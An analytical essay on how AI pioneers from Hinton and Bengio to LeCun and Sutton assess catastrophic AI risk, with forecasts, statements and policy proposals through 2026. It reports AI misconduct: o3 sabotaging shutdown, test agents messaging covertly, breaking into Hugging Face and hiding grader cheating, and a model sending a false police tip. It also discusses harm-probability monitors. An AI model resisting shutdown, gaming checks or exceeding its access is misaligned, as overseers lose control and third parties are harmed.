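Knowing more than people would not by itself make a machine seek control. To explain why one might, Hinton used the argument that Omohundro had made in 2008 and Bostrom had popularised. An effective system must be able to set its own subgoals, as Newell and Simon's traveller did by deciding to get to the airport first. Hinton told Rothman that "get more control" is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and that nobody knew how to prevent machines from adopting it.

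Hinton thought a machine would not need a body to take over. At the MIT conference, he said it would have learned how to manipulate people from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", so even if it could not pull levers itself, it could get people to pull them. I. J. Good had imagined something similar in 1970, a machine that took over by advising its operators. Hinton had a better example of how a machine might learn to manipulate people, because language models had by then been trained on much of what people have written about persuasion.

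This reason was the most speculative of the three in 2023, because that year's chatbots mostly answered questions and did not pursue goals for long. LeCun objected, much as Steven Pinker had in 2014, that a desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Hinton's argument does not depend on such a desire.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio changed his mind more slowly than Hinton. TIME describes his reaction to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as "visceral", but his own essay gives a less dramatic account. He first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, and took the ones he found as evidence that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was impressed by its performance. He had not expected a machine to master language so soon.

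In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was noticeably better at reasoning than earlier models. Bengio thought it likely that the design was fundamentally the same and that OpenAI had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. If scale alone could improve reasoning this much, human-level AI might not require the discoveries he had expected. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he thought might supply the reasoning that models still lacked. He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

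That range is narrow for someone who had just been so surprised. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, is less specific. It says that many experts think superhuman abilities could arrive in a few years, but that they could also take decades.

Bengio also worried about misuse. Language models had learned a great deal about how people behave, and anyone with a little skill could adapt one to a harmful purpose at almost no cost. That spring, a program called Auto-GPT showed how easily people could turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on the internet. Bengio began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

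### How a machine might go rogue

He set out the argument step by step in May 2023. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that might act in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He then reasons as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it has more memory, can read faster and can pool what its copies learn.
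3. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
4. Such a system would be potentially rogue if its goals did not guarantee that it would avoid harming people.
5. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know how to build superintelligence.

Bengio accepts that a dangerous machine might never be built or do any harm, but he describes several ways one could come about. The simplest is that someone who wants to kill a great many people builds one deliberately. Such people exist, but they usually lack the means. Bengio fears that a published recipe for such a machine would give them the means, and he notes that people found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release.

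This route needs a further assumption, because governments and companies would also have powerful machines, and probably more of them than the attacker. Bengio's conclusion is more convincing where attacking is easier than defending. For instance, one person may be able to release a new virus, while vaccinating everyone takes years.

People might also create a rogue AI by accident. Bengio imagines someone asking a machine to stop climate change without explaining clearly enough what counts as harm. The machine designs a virus that kills most of humanity, because people are the main obstacle to its goal. Wiener's monkey's paw illustrates the same problem. Bengio also compares the machine to a company. Society wants companies to provide useful things, but because this is hard to measure, it tells them to make profits within the law. A factory that saves $10 million by polluting a river and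 pays a $1 million fine has increased its profits without serving society's purpose. A large company may also lobby to change the law. Bengio expects a more intelligent system to find more such loopholes.

A machine that learns from rewards might seize control of the reward. Researchers call this "wireheading", after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains so much that they stopped eating. The machine might then do anything to keep the reward coming, including stopping people from interfering. McCarthy had described nearly the same case decades earlier but thought such systems too primitive to matter. By 2023, companies were using rewards to train their chatbots.

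Finally, competition could produce rogue machines without anyone intending it. Companies and armies keep the systems that work best, and systems that act on their own may often work better than those that wait for permission. Bengio concluded that people should not build a survival instinct into machines, and that the safest AI would have no goals and would only help people understand the world.

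### Why researchers might look away

In his August essay, Bengio tried to explain why he had taken so long to change his mind. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, he wrote, so they find it painful to think that it might be "greatly destructive", and they look for reassuring arguments. He often thought about his grandchild, who was twenty months old. He also corrected a BBC headline that described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, and said he had never told anyone that he felt this way. Fortune had printed "You could say I feel lost" as a quotation from the interview behind that headline.

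A psychological explanation like this can account for a mistake, but it can't show that someone has made one. People who warn of catastrophe have motives too, and a researcher who has announced a dramatic change of mind may find it hard to reverse. Bengio conceded that his own thinking was probably biased. He compared the disagreement among experts to models that fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions where there is no data. Nobody has experience of machines more intelligent than people, so experts can share the same knowledge and still disagree.

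Bengio also thought people disagreed about what it means to be cautious. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and considered it conservative to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio suggested that a scientist should avoid claims without good evidence, as Fermi did, but that someone deciding what to do should think like Szilard.

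### Two public statements

In March 2023 Bengio signed the first of two well-known statements, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting. The signatories called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories would not. They asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and also mentioned propaganda and job losses. Russell signed, as did John Hopfield, who had devised an influential neural network in 1982. So did Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, neither of whom is a pioneer of AI.

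Hinton refused to sign. "China's not going to stop developing it for six months," he told Rothman. Vinge had made much the same argument against restraint in 1993. LeCun, who disagreed completely with Hinton about the danger, also refused, because he saw no point in slowing research down. No leading company announced a pause in response.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published the second statement on 30 May. Its single sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were building the systems in question, also signed.

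The sentence was short enough for people with very different views to accept. It gives no probability of extinction or explanation of how it might happen, and it proposes no measures. Signing it therefore commits someone to less than signing the pause letter, although the sentence names a worse harm.

### The Nobel Prize and Hinton's odds

Hinton and Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. According to the University of Toronto, Hinton said at a news conference afterwards that he hoped AI would bring great benefits, especially in health care, but that nobody knew whether people could control things more intelligent than themselves.

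Hinton repeated the warning in his short speech at the Nobel banquet on 10 December (Hinton, 2024, *Banquet speech*). He began with surveillance, online fraud, new viruses and weapons that choose whom to kill, then turned to the "longer term existential threat" from machines more intelligent than people. He said that safety would not be the top priority if companies seeking short-term profits built these machines.

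In the Stockholm interview, Hinton said he wished he had worried sooner. He said Turing had more or less implied in the early 1950s that "we're finished" once machines become smarter than people. Turing did expect machines to take control, but he did not say this would end humanity.

Hinton also answered, in effect, the critics who thought he ignored discrimination. He considered it serious but easier to deal with in machines than in people. Someone can freeze a program that recommends parole and measure whether it treats black and white prisoners differently, whereas people who know they are being watched may behave better. This is a good point about simple programs, but it would apply less well to a machine that could tell when someone was testing it, which was Bostrom's worry about the treacherous turn.

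Hinton has given odds on the arrival of machines smarter than people and on what happens to humanity. Journalists often quote his odds without saying which of the two they refer to.

| Date | What Hinton was estimating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | When AI would arrive | Not before 2070 |
| March 2023 | Whether AI could wipe out humanity | "Not inconceivable" |
| Late 2023 | The chance of AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 50% |
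| 6 December 2024 | The chance of AI smarter than people in 4 to 19 years | 50% |
| Before late December 2024 | The chance of a catastrophic outcome for humanity | 10% |
| Late December 2024 | The chance of human extinction within thirty years | 10% to 20% |

Hinton explained that the 2024 estimate of a machine's arrival is the earlier estimate minus a year. The last two figures come from the Irish Examiner's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, a headline that makes the change in odds sound firmer than it was. When the BBC asked Hinton whether he had revised his figure of one in ten, he began his answer with "Not really".

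The estimate of extinction risk also depends on how likely machines smarter than people are to arrive. Suppose there is a 75% chance that they will exist within thirty years, and that AI could cause extinction only if they do. An overall risk of 10% to 20% then means a risk of about 13% to 27% once they arrive. Hinton did not derive his figures from this or any other calculation. In the Stockholm interview he said that anyone who is sure that all will be well, or sure that machines will take over, is "crazy". His odds are best read as meaning that he is sure of neither outcome.

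### Others who became worried

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, changed his mind at about the same time. He is best known for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and did not develop any of AI's main methods. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless". He and a colleague had asked it when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it gave a date. A year later he told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse the human race.

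Hofstadter had spent his career arguing that human thought is subtle and hard to imitate, so AI's progress challenged more than his estimate of when machines would match it. He feared that machines would make people seem insignificant and might also harm them. Turing had predicted something like this in 1951, when he said that people would feel greatly humbled.

Andrew Yao is an eminent Chinese computer scientist but not a pioneer of AI; he won the Turing Award for 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. In October 2023 he wrote a paper on the extreme risks of AI with Hinton, Bengio and others. It is less clear that he had changed his mind, since he had not been known for dismissing such risks.

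Yao, Hinton and Bengio also signed a statement in September 2024 with about a dozen other scientists from several countries. They warned that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that they wanted each country to have an authority to respond to AI incidents, and an international body to make sure that states registered powerful models and set "tripwires", or warning signs that call for action. Developers would promise not to build systems that copy themselves, seek power or deceive their makers. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund independent research on how to verify such promises.

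The signatories said that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". This sounds more urgent than Hinton's estimate three months later that machines smarter than people were probably at least four years away. The two are consistent if the signatories were referring partly to misuse, which does not require a machine smarter than people. Hinton had refused to support a pause because China would not stop, so it mattered that Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, signed a call for international limits.

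### What happened after the warnings

Events since 2023 have supported Bengio and Hinton best on the speed of AI progress. Bengio had thought that neural networks mainly lacked deliberate reasoning. In 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and later systems have gone much further. Bengio was right that the gap would close soon, but partly for the wrong reason, because the systems improved largely through larger training runs and practice at reasoning in words rather than through the method he had been developing.

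The periods they forecast have not yet begun. Both run from about 2028 to 2043, counted from when each man made his estimate. Hinton's previous estimate of 2070 already looks much too late.

Some evidence also suggests that AI systems will resist being switched off. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio cites self-preservation and deception in AI agents as reasons for concern. In one experiment that year, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 runs.

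This is roughly what Omohundro's chess robot would do, but o3 may not have reasoned that way. Its training had rewarded it for getting round obstacles to a correct answer, and it may have treated the shutdown as another obstacle. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who relies on an off switch, but Hinton's and Bengio's fears that a machine would pursue control for long, or succeed against people trying to stop it, remain conjecture.

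Bengio has since told the World Economic Forum that AI systems have goals "that we did not put in". Samuel had insisted in 1960 that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. He might have replied to Bengio that people did put these goals in, through the text they chose and the behaviour they rewarded. But Samuel thought a programmer could always change an unwanted goal, and nobody can simply look up where a goal is in a neural network.

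## Pioneers who reject the warnings

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said in October 2026 that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Other well-known researchers also reject the warnings, sometimes for conflicting reasons. LeCun thinks people will keep machines under control, while Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expects machines to succeed us and encourages people to be proud of it.

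### LeCun on what language models lack

LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes AMI Labs as a Paris-based company that builds world models for industry. A world model predicts what will happen if a machine takes a certain action. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, while raising $1 billion for his own venture, LeCun warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. He therefore has money as well as a reputation at stake when he calls language models a dead end. He repeated that claim at a conference in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

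In one argument, LeCun compares a language model with a small child. He has estimated in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes take in about two million bytes a second. That comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. By looking, the child learns that a dropped cup falls and that a hidden toy still exists, which LeCun thinks a machine can't learn properly from text. But the comparison counts bytes rather than useful information, and most of what a child sees is the same as a moment before.

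Another argument is about planning. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose each word has a probability *e* of introducing an error that later words never correct. The chance that an answer of *n* words is right is then (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *e* at 1%, an answer of 100 words is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 words about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded in 2023 that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

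The formula no longer applies if a model can correct its own mistakes. If it corrects 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, a 1,000-word answer is right about 99% of the time. Models that reason in words do correct themselves. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel describes models that try one approach to a mathematics problem, detect that it is wrong and start again.

AI's capabilities in 2026 count against LeCun here. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, reports that in September OpenAI's agents solved a $1 million problem about whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. A single uncorrected error can ruin a long proof, so a system that could not recover from errors would be unlikely to have found one.

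LeCun now says that today's AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He told reporters this in Seoul on 12 October, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report. He added that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no machine will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity.

That is a large exception, because breaking into a computer is a software task. The evidence from other fields is less clear. Anthropic announced in September that agents running its model Claude had found a new enzyme system, but the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says his team had studied the same system for four years and described it to Claude in unpublished drafts. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts.

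LeCun's doubts about language models are also less reassuring than they sound, because AMI Labs is trying to build machines that can plan and understand the physical world. If it succeeds, those doubts will no longer be a reason for LeCun or anyone else to feel safe.

### Domination and guardrails

LeCun also argued, in a 2019 *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. People have that drive because their ancestors lived in groups where rank affected survival, and machines have no such ancestors. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone and have little interest in ruling each other.

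In a public exchange the same year, Stuart Russell answered LeCun with Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee instead of one that plays chess. LeCun replied that competent designers could add new terms to a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved in an unforeseen way.

In 2022 LeCun worked this into a proposal for a new kind of AI. The machine uses a world model to predict the result of each possible plan, adds up the penalties for that result and carries out the plan with the lowest total. Some penalties concern the task, while others, which he calls guardrails, concern harm. The designers fix the guardrails so that the machine can't unlearn them.

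Suppose the coffee robot can cross the kitchen in 20 seconds or go round it in 30, and its designers count knocking over a child as a 10,000-second delay. If the robot predicts a 1% chance of hitting a child in the kitchen, the kitchen route counts as 20 + 100 = 120 seconds, so the robot goes round. If it wrongly predicts a 0.01% chance, the kitchen route counts as only 21 seconds, so it walks through. The guardrail is the same in both cases, but it protects the child only if the prediction is good. The designers also have to think of everything that matters, which is the problem Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw.

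LeCun and Russell disagree here about a factual question, whether the first serious mistakes will be small enough to correct. LeCun expects people to discover the missing terms through small accidents and correct them, as engineers did with aircraft. He said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. Russell fears that the first serious mistake could be too big to correct. After a plane crash, investigators are still alive to learn from it, and strict regulators also oversee the jet industry.

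### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI was testing agents built on unreleased models, using a benchmark in which agents exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found they could leave each other messages in the folder names of an internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned work to one another. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of these had already obtained the right answers by cheating and were trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could hide the cheating.

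LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is right about the sandboxes. OpenAI says it also had monitors that would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance, but it wasn't using them on these tests.

But nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. The Batch reports that the agents that did so recognised the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical, and went ahead anyway. OpenAI gives training that reinforced cheating as one of the causes, so LeCun's remark is true only if "asked" covers whatever the training happened to reward. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in was ambiguous in the same way.

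The incident therefore supports LeCun's view of how to prevent such accidents, and Russell's view that a machine can easily acquire an aim nobody chose for it. The agents were only trying to pass a test, so the incident is not evidence of a wish to rule.

### Sutton expects a succession

Sutton and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. With one of Sutton's main techniques, a program learns from the difference between one prediction and the next. If a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, and a move later at 60%, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to, say, 51%, without waiting for the game to end. Samuel's checkers program had done something similar.

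Sutton also considers language models a dead end. He told Patel that they imitate people who understand the world but have no goal that would distinguish good actions from bad ones. He also said they are never really surprised, because an unexpected reply from a user does not change them. Patel objected that companies already give models the goal of solving mathematics problems. Sutton agreed that this is a goal, but he thought the physical world was different because a machine has to learn from experience what its actions lead to there.

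This doesn't make Sutton expect AI to stay weak. He thinks that machines which learn from experience will do much better, and he gives a four-part argument about where that leads:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
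4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. The last step of his argument is the least secure because intelligence does not by itself bring power, which is also a problem for Turing's prediction of 1951. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, has suggested how AI might gain that power. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes him telling Nobel laureates that in 2026 people are "voluntarily handing over control to AI, with no escape required". Brundage thinks that companies rushing to compete could lose control even if almost nobody wants that. But he thinks people could still choose differently, whereas Sutton thinks the long-term outcome is settled.

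Sutton's forecast is close to what Hinton fears, so their main disagreement is about values. Sutton asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. He thinks we should be proud that life is now producing minds it has designed and can understand. He says people can choose whether to see these machines as their offspring or as strangers. Sutton also considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

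Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but didn't find them comforting, as Sutton does. The Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He wanted people to try to give AI good values, as parents do with their children without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable, because people who object to it would be unable to refuse it.

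Sutton does see one danger in the pooling of knowledge that Hinton admired. He pointed out that a mind that takes in what its copies have learned may also take in viruses or "hidden goals", and could lose itself that way. OpenAI says one cause of the July break-in was that agents adopted goals from one another, so something like this may already have happened on a small scale.

The progress of 2026 makes Sutton's second and third steps look more plausible, but it doesn't show whether people should welcome the result. His politics follow partly from his hopes. According to the abstract of a talk he gave in February, he wants decentralised cooperation and opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" (Sutton, *The future of AI*, 2026). In a speech in Shanghai, he said that the people and organisations who stoke fear of AI are those who benefit from it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI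 fear exaggerated*, 2025).

Barto, who supervised Sutton's doctorate, raised a different concern when they won the award in March 2025. He told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was poor engineering practice, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. His criticism applies to what companies already do, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. LeCun's complaint about the leaky sandboxes is similar.

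### Brooks on slow deployment

Rodney Brooks, the former head of MIT's AI laboratory, changed robotics in the 1980s by building robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning about symbols. He thinks people see an impressive result and wrongly expect the world to change soon afterwards. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, his August 2026 essay, separates several processes that they confuse. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, while hype can spread in months. Even software typically needs twenty years or more to reach mass use, and a technology has to be in wide use for over fifty years before it reshapes the economy.

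Self-driving taxis are one of Brooks's main examples. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the staff could not keep up with the requests, so stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks describes the incident in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and concludes that such cars depend on far more human help than passengers can see.

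He is also wary of language models, which he thinks produce "something that sounds like an answer". When he asked ChatGPT how to get a program running on a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. He expects the important work of the next ten years to be building mechanisms that keep such models "boxed in".

Brooks has published dated predictions since 1 January 2018 and checks them every year. The table lists some of them, with results from his scorecard and from his summer 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

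| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers agree on the "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was aiming for ten |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
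| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks's record is better than Simon's or Minsky's, but most of his predictions were also safer. A prediction of "not before 2028" is wrong only if something arrives early, and new technologies usually arrive late. Brooks admits that he did not foresee that language models would be the next big thing.

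In EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks argued that truly intelligent robots would take much longer than people expected, which would give everyone time to adapt. This is reassuring only if AI has to be in wide use before it can do serious harm. The July break-in suggests that it does not, since the models were still in testing, had no robot bodies and had reached no customers. Six months before the break-in, however, Brooks had said that the real difficulty would be boxing such systems in.

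A reader asked Brooks whether generative AI might be shortening the old cycles. Brooks replied that the reader was mistaken to think this time is different. He may be right about taxis and home robots. But Good argued that machines able to design better machines would differ from every earlier invention, and the history of those inventions can't show whether Good was wrong.

### Ng on fear and regulation

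Andrew Ng is not quite a pioneer in the sense used here, but he helped start Google Brain and taught AI to a very large number of people. He has compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Michael Jordan, an important figure in machine learning, says much the same of the word "superintelligence" (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

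Ng thinks the industry stokes these fears to win publicity and shape regulation. He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them and keep out smaller competitors. LeCun disagrees about the publicity, and told Forlini that company heads who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The latest wave of warnings began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Constantin's reporting attributed the wave to people imitating his post rather than to a coordinated campaign. Ng's suspicion also doesn't fit Hinton, who left his company before he spoke out. A warning can still be true if it suits a company. Ng has written that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees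 with them.

The main disagreement is over how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Ng told the Senate forum that the chance was about one in 10 million over a century, which amounts to 800 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Hinton's lower estimate, 10% within thirty years, amounts to 800 million. A costly safety rule might be absurd if Ng is right and easily justified if Hinton is. Nobody has data that could establish either estimate.

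Ng does want some regulation, and in his statement to the forum he proposed stricter rules for applications that reach more people, since a chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100. Such rules would protect small companies and make sense for harms that grow with the number of users. But they would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents had no users.

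In response to that incident, his newsletter calls for better engineering rather than a pause in development. It recommends that companies train agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules, isolate their test environments and use passwords that soon expire. Since the incidents, Anthropic has cut all its internal tests off from the live internet, and OpenAI says it has done the same for its riskier research.

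Most people who fear loss of control would welcome these measures but doubt that companies will take enough of them in time without being forced to. Russell said in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). The incidents of 2026 partly support him, because the companies introduced some obvious precautions only after their agents had caused damage elsewhere, but the incidents don't show that the next failure will be much worse.

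### Harms that are happening now

Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender object to the warnings for another reason. None of them invented any of AI's main methods. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team until the company forced them out, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 they and Angelina McMillan-Major published a paper on the dangers of "stochastic parrots", their name for language models that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The dangers were biased text, environmental harm from training, and readers mistaking fluent nonsense for knowledge.

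When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, the four replied that the letter was about imaginary risks. They pointed instead to companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of powerful digital minds shifts blame from companies to machines. If a landlord's software unfairly rejects a tenant, for example, the people who chose to buy the software and follow its decision are responsible. The four wanted companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic material and answer for what their products do.

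Part of this objection is a testable claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested it in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

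That is good evidence about the public's attention, but weaker evidence about legislators' time or research money, where a choice between the two may be harder to avoid. The European Union's AI Act, at least, covers both, listing disinformation as well as loss of control among the risks of powerful models.

The other part of the disagreement is about values, so no new AI capability can settle it. Extinction may never happen, but someone who multiplies harms by their probabilities may still put it ahead of harms that have already happened, such as Robert Williams's night in a Michigan cell, because extinction would affect everyone. Gebru and Bender think this reasoning lets society neglect the people AI is already hurting, who are often poor or belong to minorities.

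The events of 2026 make the two kinds of harm harder to separate. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, and OpenAI could not notify the owners because the agents had removed the account information. A Claude model sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. These incidents were both failures of control and the sort of careless automation that Gebru, Mitchell and Bender had complained about for years.

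Mitchell had already connected the two while working at Hugging Face, seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into the company. In February 2025, she and three colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

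## What the pioneers asked governments and companies to do, 2025 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio shared Mitchell's worry about autonomous agents, and in 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero to build an alternative to them. In 2023 he and Hinton had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction that proposed no measures. Over the next three years they endorsed proposals for specific machines, laws and treaties, which are easier to dispute than a general warning.

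### An AI without goals

Bengio concluded in 2023 that the safest AI would only help people understand the world. In an April 2025 talk, he called such a system "Scientist AI". While an agent told to raise a company's profits looks for actions that will do so, Scientist AI would only answer questions, such as how likely an action is to break the law. It would have no stake in the answer, so unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it would have no reason to stop people from switching it off.

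Companies are unlikely to give up agents, so Bengio also proposed using Scientist AI to monitor them. In a simple version, the monitor estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the probability is above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low. If it were one in a thousand, and an agent took a thousand unrelated actions a day, each just under the limit, the chance of at least one serious harm that day would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. A limit of one in a million would reduce this to about 0.1%. But the monitor would then have to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk, for events that have hardly ever happened. LeCun's guardrails also depend on good predictions.

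A machine without goals could still cause trouble. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve some aim and carrying out each answer. Its predictions could also influence events, as in Solomonoff's example of the bank.

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany together awarded LawZero C$300 million (US$216 million), according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). That is a lot for AI safety research but little by the industry's standards. Anthropic has committed about $1 trillion to infrastructure, according to Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). That is more than four thousand times the LawZero award.

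### A report without recommendations

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023. It reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. The second edition's writers included Cameron Jones, who had tested whether language models could pass for human. Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu were among the senior advisers for a shorter update by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025).

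The report recommends no policies. This fits Bengio's view in 2023 that scientists and decision-makers need different kinds of caution. The first edition described the decision-makers' problem as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened. Reviewing the evidence can help a government recognize this dilemma but doesn't settle when it should act.

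### Machines that care for people

Hinton expects people to build agents anyway, so he wants those agents to care about us. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards her child. Ten years earlier, he had mentioned mothers and babies as the one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He now wanted developers to copy that relationship, though he admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

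Hinton explained the idea further in a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, described in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). His example, similar to Bengio's from 2023, was an AI asked to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent AI might get rid of people, but a really intelligent one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. But understanding what people meant is different from caring about it, and Hinton said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

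The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the image collection used in the 2012 competition, disagreed with Hinton at the Las Vegas conference. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. LeCun considered Hinton's proposal a simpler version of his own, which was to give AI guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans.

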